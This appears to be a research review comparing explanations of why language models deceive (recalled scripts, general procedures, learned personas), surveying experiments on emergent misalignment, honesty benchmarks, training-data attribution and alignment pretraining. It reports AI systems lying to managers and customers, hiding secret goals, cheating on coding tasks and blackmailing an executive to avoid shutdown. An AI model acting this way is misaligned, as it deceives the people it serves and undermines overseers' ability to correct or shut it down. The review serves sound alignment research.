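If a better experiment confirmed that models lie when it helps them and tell the truth when it doesn't, that would be evidence against the view that they follow a fixed script. A model reproducing a story in which a trader denies everything would deny everything to Amy too, whether or not she had read the message.

A model following a flexible script could still pass the test. Fiction and court reports contain plenty of people who keep quiet while they are safe and confess once the boss has the evidence. The test has only two conditions, so a model that had read both kinds of scene could pick the one that fits the prompt without working out what any lie would achieve.

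The slope questions were convincing because there were far more of them than the training data could contain. A test of deception could also cover many cases by varying more conditions. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether the manager can see the log and whether a colleague might tell her, give 1,024 combinations. If a model gave the answer that benefited it in most of them, including odd ones that no author would bother to write about, a collection of recalled scenes would be a poor explanation.

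Even then, the model could be adding up separate habits, such as confessing more to people who know more. With a general procedure, by contrast, one fact would change how much another matters. In the follow-up, for example, Amy's knowledge should have mattered only if she was going to read the report.

Another test could use the model's written reasoning. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a way to find the point at which a model becomes committed to deceiving. Researchers keep the reasoning trace up to a given sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and count how many continuations end in deception. If the rate jumped after sentences about what the listener could check, in games, offices and negotiations alike, that would suggest the model used the same step in each setting.

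### Who supplied the strategy

Shkolnikov's last experiment gave the trader more help with each of three prompts. The first stated only its role. The second added the goal of preserving its gains and the fact that it would forfeit them by naming the source. The third added instructions to describe the trade as the result of public analysis and leave out the source.

Stating the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. If the models could readily work out the tactic from the goal, the second and third prompts should have had similar effects. The gap between the two prompts remained large when the models reasoned before answering, at 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. He measured this after cutting off each reasoning trace before it revealed the answer.

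This is hard for the procedure view to explain, since a general procedure should be able to find tactics that serve a goal. But the result may reflect tendency more than ability. A model trained to be honest might be able to work out that concealment would serve its goal, yet not use it until the prompt told it to. Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that models are unable to derive deceptive strategies. He also didn't preregister this experiment, though he had preregistered the others.

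He argues more broadly that even if a model were really sensitive to what Amy knows, that wouldn't show where its strategy came from. Someone can deceive an audience by reading out a misleading statement that another person devised. Similarly, a model's strategy could come from the prompt or from its training data, and new behavior may recombine patterns it learned in training. He knows of no experiment that rules this out and shows that a model has a deceptive goal of its own.

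That is a strong argument against reading independent motives into these results, but it doesn't show whether the models used procedures or recalled text. The Command R models' ability to calculate slopes came from their training data, and it was still a procedure. If the prompt didn't supply the trader's strategy, training must have, and the model could have learned it as a general method or as a set of scenes about dishonest traders. Varying the prompt can narrow down which of these it learned, but it can't identify the texts the model learned from, because the training data is the same in every condition.

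## The view that training text sets the character the model plays

A model with a general method for deceiving still needs a reason to use it, and that reason might come from the character the model expects to play. On this view, training text changes what kind of character the model predicts it is speaking as, and that character then uses whatever abilities the model has. The bookkeeping model might have learned a motive from novels in which frightened clerks hide their mistakes, and a method from thousands of ordinary emails that reassure somebody.

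The fullest version of the view is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. They predict that training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. They expect the resulting intentions to be human-like, but the model's abilities limit how well it can carry them out, so a stronger model playing the same character would lie more convincingly.

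In one example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips and that it would talk about AI assistants in general terms. It gave the user a bland answer that didn't mention paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from text about dangerous AI. Evading a question with generalities is common in all kinds of conversation. But the opening remark had already given the model a secret to keep, so the example only shows how a model completes a character that someone else has started.

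*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides better evidence that a model's ability to deceive can differ from its inclination to do so. It compares models instructed to deceive simulated customers with models that only have an incentive to. Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived often when instructed but much less when it only had an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro deceived often even without an instruction. Further training for honesty reduced incentive-driven deception, but training that favored the company didn't significantly increase it, so changing a model's role doesn't always have the expected effect.

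### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence for this view comes from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such harmful answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected, but 6% on a wider set of 48.

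The character view explains this as an inference about the author. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious. Training on such code therefore makes a malicious assistant more probable, and that assistant is malicious on topics other than code too. Writing insecure code is not a sign of malice if the user asks for it, perhaps for a class on security. Betley's team found that this change of context largely removed the broad misalignment, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

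Giving the insecure code an educational context doesn't always reduce misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A statistical measure of the first training step showed only a small difference in the expected direction.

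### Dishonesty after training on wrong answers

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of training that leads models to praise dictators also makes them dishonest. They fine-tuned three open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics and mistaken medical advice, and, for comparison, on correct examples from the same subjects. They later added finance and law.

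They measured dishonesty with two benchmarks. MASK asks a model plainly what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. In one case, a fine-tuned model told customers that a product was healthy although it knew the product was under investigation for harmful substances. DeceptionBench has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and counts the cases in which the reasoning matches the model's belief but the answer contradicts it.

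Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8 for honesty on the MASK scenarios that provide the relevant facts and 44.1 on those about disinformation. Higher scores mean more honest answers.

| Subject | Provided facts: trained on correct examples | Provided facts: trained on badly wrong examples | Disinformation: trained on correct examples | Disinformation: trained on badly wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
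| Code | 43.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 36.5 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| Medicine | 74.5 | 32.5 | 85.6 | 98.4 |
| Finance | 64.2 | 18.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Law | 65.7 | 16.8 | not reported | not reported |

The drops for finance and law are very large, and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar ones. None of these datasets consisted of stories about lying under pressure, so the models can't have learned a script for these scenarios from fine-tuning. They may have learned such scripts in pretraining, but if so, something in the bad advice made the models more likely to use them.

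However, the results are uneven. Fine-tuning on insecure code made Qwen2.5-7B slightly more honest than fine-tuning on correct code did. Bad medical advice made it almost perfectly honest about disinformation, and good medical advice also made it much more honest. In a third set of scenarios, about statistics, its score fell from 50 to below 15 even after training on correct examples, so fine-tuning of any kind can change these scores.

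The differences on DeceptionBench were smaller. Llama's deception rate was 26.9% originally, 34.5% after training on badly wrong medical advice, and 22.2% after training on correct advice. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was slightly lower after training on badly wrong mathematics (20.0%) than after training on correct mathematics (21.7%). The benchmark has only 180 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

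Llama scored 47.8 for provided facts on MASK before any of this training, and 62.8 after training on 10,000 ordinary instructions. When the researchers added 100 pieces of bad medical advice to those instructions, it scored 50.4, so a small amount of bad data canceled most of that gain. Larger shares of bad advice took the score well below its starting point, to 33.9 at 20%. The models kept their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they hadn't become dishonest by forgetting facts.

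A simpler explanation is that the models learned to give wrong answers. Bad advice consists of confident false statements, even if it may not teach a model to deceive a manager. MASK partly guards against this problem, because a model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure isn't contradicting itself. But a model that answers erratically could still look dishonest, just as the trader models' random errors about an equipment log could have been mistaken for lies.

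Other papers report the same general pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, deception increased more consistently than other kinds of misbehavior. The size of the increase varied a great deal, and every model also became less coherent. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned toward narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. All three types told more deceptive lies on average than the original models, and the narcissistic ones told the most. In the paper's study of people, this kind of lying was also most strongly associated with narcissism, though one might have expected Machiavellianism. The character view would predict this match if the models had learned how narcissistic people behave, but the differences between the three types were small compared with the variation within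 them.

### Which examples of bad advice mattered

If bad advice works by changing the assistant's character, some pieces should reveal more about that character than others. In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, showed that pieces of bad career advice differ in their effects. Removing the most influential fifth of the advice made OLMo 3 7B less misaligned, while removing the least influential fifth made it more misaligned. The researchers repeated each experiment 12 times with different random seeds.

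The researchers divided the examples, ranked by score, into tenths and trained a separate model on each. The top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points below. The rates in between mostly followed the ranking. Training on just 5% of the examples could produce a rate of 60% or only 20%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

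The influence also carried over between types of question. The 44 test questions fell into three groups, covering the model's outlook (what it would do as ruler of the world), everyday problems (what to do about a husband) and safety (how to put out a pan of burning oil). A ranking of examples based on one group predicted which ones would cause misaligned answers in the other groups almost as well as in its own. A change of character would have this effect, because the same assistant answers all the questions. So would a general habit of giving bad advice, though this is a less natural explanation for answers about ruling the world.

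Models differed in which examples mattered. Two runs of the same model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar set of bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Removing examples from OLMo's training data according to another model's ranking generally had less effect than using OLMo's own. This is some evidence against the character view, because if an example matters by revealing a bad character, models trained on a lot of text about people should mostly have similar rankings. Perhaps each model learned a somewhat different range of characters in pretraining, but the experiment didn't test this.

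It is also unclear what the influential examples have in common. They tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of the ranking. One of the top ten tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. Another advises a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the bottom ten recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The top examples are so absurd that they could pass for sarcasm, and Marks and colleagues suggest that bad medical advice might make a model expect a sarcastic assistant as well as a malicious one. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation.

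Some examples may also just be better at teaching the model to give bad career advice. Training on only the least influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%. The experiment measured misalignment in general, so different examples could do the most to make a model deceptive.

### Tracing a trait instead of a reply

An ordinary influence score estimates how much a training text contributed to the particular words of a reply. For the bookkeeping model's message to the manager, the score might be highest for texts about invoices, which wouldn't explain why the model was inclined to mislead her. *Concept Influence*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in February 2026, instead scores training texts by their influence on a trait, such as a tendency to mislead.

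The method relies on the finding that some traits correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. At each layer, the activity is a long list of numbers, and a direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results measures how strongly the trait is present:

$$f_v(\theta) = v^{\top} a(x,\theta)$$

Here *a* is the activity at one layer when the model with parameters θ processes the text *x*, and *v* is the direction for a trait such as "evil". In an ordinary influence score, *f* is the log-probability of a completion. Concept Influence replaces that log-probability with the new quantity and leaves the rest of the calculation much the same. The score then estimates how far a training example pushes the model toward the trait, whatever words the example uses.

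In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with a violent reply that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. The researchers grouped the training examples by subject and compared the two methods. Ordinary influence scores picked out groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which have more to do with cruelty than with the wording of the reply.

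The researchers also fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and trained again. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence scores on all four. For insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a small, high-influence subset gave around 10%. Computing Concept Influence took about as long as computing ordinary influence scores. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the direction was 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely when the training examples were unlike the test questions, as with mistakes in mathematics.

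The advantage was less clear on real data. On a set of volunteer-written conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic, Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary scores at choosing very small safe subsets but better at choosing larger ones. The shortcut did best. A model trained on the 5% of the data it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and had an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

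Concept Influence could help trace deception, since a direction for dishonesty would apply both to lies about invoices and to lies about laboratory tests. However, the main experiments covered evil and sycophancy, not dishonesty. The method also can't establish that a character was responsible for an output, because researchers choose the trait in advance. It will rank the training examples by their effect on "evil" even if the output had some other cause.

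### Whether "character" explains anything

Saying that a model lied because it was playing a liar explains nothing if the lie is the only evidence for that character. The view needs evidence of the character that is independent of the behavior the character is supposed to explain.

Nadaf looked for a representation of the character inside a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same response after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because only the introduction changed, the difference in internal activity during the response reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance. When Nadaf removed this shared pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers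 fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is the strongest evidence that "character" refers to something in the model, although it comes from a single model. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the removal result may only show that the model couldn't learn from its examples. Nadaf's result from adding the pattern doesn't have this problem.

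A real character should also be consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although two of them were among the most harmful of the six. The version trained on insecure code also picked its harmful answers as its own only 14% of the time when an alternative was available.

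These answers can't test the character view if admitting to harm and denying it both count as playing a villain. A supporter could count both, since a deceitful character would claim to be good. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without changing how a model describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, they found that harmful behavior and self-description corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in the models' activity, which makes the character look more like a loose collection of traits than a person.

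*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different account, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. The fine-tuned models gave more extreme ratings on questionnaires answered in character, and their answers varied more when they were asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. Some apparently villainous behavior might therefore come from a model playing the usual assistant poorly. This could also explain some of the dishonesty on MASK, since a model that plays its role less steadily will contradict itself more often.

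Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize the profit of a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. It may have been playing a ruthless trader. But neural networks can learn to pursue goals from rewards alone, as those that taught themselves chess and Go did, so enough post-training might give a model goals that belong to no character.

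### Predictions that set this view apart

The character view predicts that training on text without deception can change how often a model lies, if the text shows what sort of agent is speaking. If models only repeated scripts, the text would need to contain something like the test scene to have this effect. If they applied a general procedure, the text would need to teach them something about beliefs and outcomes, which wrong answers about loans hardly do. The dishonesty that followed training on bad financial and legal advice therefore favors the character view, unless the models just learned a habit of saying false things.

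On this view, the context of identical examples should matter too. Researchers could test this by presenting the same mistaken medical advice in one dataset as answers to trusting patients and in another as answers to a teacher who has asked for common errors. Only a model trained on the first dataset should become less honest on MASK, even though both datasets contain the same false statements. Hu and colleagues compared wrong examples with correct ones, which changes the statements as well as the character.

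A change of character should also affect a model's inclination to deceive more than its skill at deceiving. Suppose fine-tuning on bad advice makes the bookkeeping model hide its mistakes more often. If only its character has changed, it should be no better than before at misleading people when told to, but it should get better at this if it has learned a procedure for deceiving.

If this view is right, describing an assistant in training text should be able to change the model's behavior, even without examples of that behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had not been trained on examples of Pangolin doing so. Training a model on essays claiming that AI systems deceive their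 developers could likewise make it more deceptive, even if the essays contain no lies for it to copy.

### The pretraining text behind the characters

Hu and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues, and *Concept Influence* all changed or traced fine-tuning examples, in most cases a few thousand short dialogues. Their results can show that fine-tuning on bad advice brings out a harmful character, but not which novels, forum threads or news reports the model originally learned about that character from.

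Two studies examine the role of pretraining text more directly. Both use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, patterns that people can often interpret. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that strongly affects emergent misalignment in an OpenAI model. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly were quotes from morally questionable characters.

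In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features. Fictional villains and accounts of people dominating others came up repeatedly. The documents came from an open collection that stood in for the models' undisclosed training data, and documents that activate a feature didn't necessarily help create it.

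Fine-tuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent. It didn't reliably make them misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and added a matching question to each. But when another model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, training on those made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% when random documents were the inspiration. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant role to a character the model has already learned, and that a short dialogue does this more efficiently than a story. They can't tell whether the dialogue format or the machine-written style made the difference.

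This counts against the simplest form of imitation, in which more stories about villains lead directly to more villainous replies. But a thousand documents in fine-tuning may have a very different effect from millions in pretraining. The direct test is to add or remove such text earlier in training. Vetter and colleagues did not have the budget for this, but others have tried it with text about AI.

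## What happens when text about AI is added or removed

A ranking only predicts which training documents mattered, and researchers can test the prediction by changing those documents and training again. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this with exam questions that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had learned to answer during one short stretch of training. The researchers used a keyword search to find the documents in that stretch that best matched the questions, replaced them with unrelated ones and repeated the training. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.8%, which shows that the search had found text that mattered. The model still scored well above a baseline of 26.9%, so it must also have learned from documents that the search missed or from earlier training.

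Retraining can show that a kind of text matters without identifying the documents responsible, and the replacement text may have effects too. Retraining is also so expensive that researchers often train each large model only once. This is a weakness, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a run with the same data in the same order.

The three views of deception predict different results when researchers add or remove training text about AI. If a model repeats scripts, stories about scheming machines should make it behave worse in situations like those in the stories and have little effect elsewhere. If it plays a character based on how its training text portrays AI, the stories should also affect its behavior in situations that none of them describes. The procedure view predicts that a model could learn to deceive from text about people, without any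 text about AI. But experiments so far have mostly measured what models tend to do rather than what they are able to do.

### Filtering and adding text in pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. One model had ordinary web text, and another had text with nearly everything about AI filtered out. The other two had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other. The documents were written as news reports, textbook chapters, film plots and other formats, and they explained the AI's choice.

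To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI that must design its successor can either give it the developers' goals or pass on its own goals and make the successor look aligned to evaluators. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 questions, which Claude based on an AI safety textbook, had no matching documents.

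The models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Text about AI in training | Matching questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned documents had a small effect in the situations they described and none in others, as one would expect if the model were recalling what the AI did in a particular scene. The aligned documents had as much effect on the held-out questions as on the matching ones. Filtering also had a broad effect. From these figures alone, one might conclude that models learn bad conduct as scripts and good conduct as part of a character.

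### Adding the documents later

That contrast disappeared when Tice and colleagues added the documents to the ordinary model later in training, either only during midtraining or only in a short final stage. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of what the earlier models had.

| When the documents appeared | Misaligned documents: matching | Misaligned documents: held-out | Aligned documents: matching | Aligned documents: held-out |
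|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 40% | 9% | 6% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| Final stage only | 74% | 68% | 1% | 1% |

Documents about misbehaving AI can therefore affect choices in situations they don't describe, which simple recall doesn't explain. The late additions are also evidence against saturation, the idea that the web already contains so many stories about evil machines that more make no difference. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 40% of held-out questions, and a modest amount of extra text raised this to 68%.

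It is harder to say why ten times as much text had less effect. Models may be influenced most by whatever they trained on last, but the model trained on misaligned documents throughout also had them in midtraining. Early in that stage, its rate of misaligned choices fell substantially, even though the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. The researchers have no explanation for this. The 40% in the first table was measured after this drop and comes from a single training run, so it is weak support for any theory about scripts.

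### What the filter and the questions measure

The filter removed much more than stories about scheming machines. It flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, including any that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". For example, it removed a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The result shows that text about AI affected the model's choices, but it doesn't show which text had that effect.

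Filtering moved the model's answers to the two-option questions further from 50%. The researchers suggest that its answers to personality questions were close to chance because it hadn't learned what an AI was, but that should also have moved its two-option answers toward 50%. With little information about AI, the model may have answered as a conscientious person would.

The order of the options probably explains only a small part of the gap. The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The ordinary model favored the first option more than the others did, which may have raised its score, but the bias was modest for most prompts.

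The two-option format is a bigger problem for the aligned documents. They all describe an AI choosing between two actions, and it usually picks the one that keeps people informed and in control. A model that learned this one rule could do well on the held-out questions without becoming more honest in general. The wording also offers clues in the examples that Tice and colleagues print, where the aligned option often mentions a drawback ("even though") and the misaligned one often includes an excuse ("since"). The same model wrote both sets of questions on much the same themes, so the held-out set only adds new cases of the same kind of test.

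The aligned documents lowered the model's scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism but barely affected broader traits such as openness and agreeableness, which suggests that they didn't change its whole character. The researchers also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but the stories did much worse than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers point out that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and that models this small may be unable to apply the example of a kind companion to a question about oversight.

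### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues next gave all the models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. When the prompt said "You are an AI assistant", the models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Text about AI in training | Matching questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 41% | 39% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 26% |
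| Misaligned documents throughout | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 47% | 41% |
| Misaligned documents in final stage only | 48% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 12% | 10% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 20% | 20% |
| Aligned documents in final stage only | 14% | 14% |

Post-training made these models slightly worse, but most of the benefit of the aligned documents remained. The researchers think the decline happened because the safety examples dealt with misuse by people and not with an AI's own deception or pursuit of power.

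Surprisingly, the model that had misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than both the ordinary model and the one with almost no text about AI. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to target in post-training, as other studies have found with toxic text. But the models that had the misaligned documents late remained slightly worse than the ordinary one, so the same kind of text can make the finished assistant better or worse depending on when it appears. The first result is especially hard to explain on the script view, because the model with the most examples of misbehavior to copy chose it less often than a model with hardly any.

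The aligned documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four of the main models broadly misaligned.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a test of these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, but omitted safety training so that it couldn't hide the documents' effect.

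On the two-option questions, the copies differed in the expected order, but by less than the smaller models had. The difference largely disappeared on more realistic tests. In one, each copy wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception, and another model checked the copy's reasoning for signs of deceit. The copies trained on aligned and on misaligned documents scored similarly. On tests of AI agents, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, none of the three copies was significantly better or worse on average.

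This is probably the most direct evidence on whether text about deceptive AI makes a capable model deceive, and it shows no clear effect. The result isn't conclusive, because 340 million tokens may be too few and the documents came after pretraining. But it fits the argument in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does. Geodesic Research, which produced the documents, also says that changing pretraining text is not a universal solution once a model goes through full commercial post-training.

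The blackmail test was an exception. The copy trained on aligned documents did better than the one trained on misaligned documents, but both did better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behavior from later training. The documents might also make the model more likely to notice that it is being tested.

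### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In Anthropic's version of the blackmail test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
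- The behavior was a side effect of other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities.
- Safety training hadn't covered situations like this one, so Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

They concluded that the last was largely responsible. At the time, most of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the test let it act on its own. Changing the pretraining-style text or improving the safety examples reduced the misbehavior, and the reduction lasted through further reinforcement learning. Even the unmodified model improved during that training. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it gives little evidence about whether training for other abilities had contributed to the blackmail.

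In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", although the rate was still high under its own name. On the character view, the name mattered because safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's idea of AI in general. A procedure for getting what the AI wants should work the same under any name. But the name could also be just a cue that triggers behavior learned in safety training, and the experiment doesn't show where the model's behavior under other names came from.

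Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what a base model expected of AI in general by training it on 14 million tokens of stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't written to resemble the tests. After the same basic chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one that hadn't been trained on the stories. In a larger experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

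This is better evidence for the character view than for scripts, because the model had no scene to copy in which an AI declines to blackmail someone. Tice and colleagues got disappointing results with fiction, perhaps because Anthropic's models were more capable or because Anthropic's stories included more about the reasons behind an AI's choices. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories matter.

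### Science fiction as the suspected source

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from science fiction. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic says it believes the source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Both statements are hypotheses, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic had traced the behavior to science fiction. The article later says it is hard to know whether the explanation is complete.

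The researchers showed that adding stories about good AI reduced misbehavior, but this doesn't establish that stories about bad AI had caused it. For example, stories about honest clerks might make the bookkeeping model less likely to hide its blank invoices, however it had learned to hide them. The researchers didn't trace the blackmail to any document or retrain the model without science fiction.

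The experiment with 14 million tokens also had no comparison model trained on the same amount of fiction about badly behaved AI, or about people. Its other model had no extra training. This matters because in OpenAI's experiment, even documents about misaligned AI made blackmail less common.

An example in the appendix suggests other possible sources. The prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests. The model reasons that it can't do so after being decommissioned, and that the affair gives it leverage. Essays on AI risk predict this line of reasoning, so the model may have learned it from them. But it could also have reasoned from the goal in the prompt and taken the idea of blackmail from crime novels and court reports. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues traced a model's refusal to consent to a shutdown partly to a scene about HAL, but also to one about a man dying of thirst.

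A direct test would remove fiction about dangerous AI from pretraining, keep other text about AI, and see whether the finished model still resorts to blackmail. Tice and colleagues used a much broader filter, and their models weren't capable enough for tests in which an AI acts on its own.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

The obvious way to stop a model from behaving badly is to train it on examples of behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of situations resembling the tests and first trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant refused to do anything wrong. They compared this with other training data, using the average rate of misbehavior on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

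| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get responses with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics and openness, then deleted them before training. The assistant refused in both sets of examples, so the difference came from what else it wrote. It gave its reasons in its visible response, not in a private reasoning trace.

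The advice data is more surprising because it is so unlike the tests. The user has the dilemma, and the assistant only discusses it. In one example, a cybersecurity specialist at a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to do more without human approval. The assistant explains why people should make that decision and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

Training on situations close to the tests reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate, broader assessment, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice did better on both the broader assessment and the original tests.

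It is less clear that reasons made the difference. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Yet the model that wrote the unrevised answers had already been instructed to follow the constitution, and those answers presumably contained reasons too. The revision may have improved the reasons, the conclusions or the attitude the assistant conveyed. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

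### When descriptions aren't enough

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect of text describing good conduct can be fragile. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers choose ships for trading runs. In one set of documents the dispatchers follow a charter, and in another they maximize profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which both principles gave the same answer.

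When the principles later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values depending on the documents a model trained on beforehand. But when Baines and colleagues replaced just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13%, even though the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

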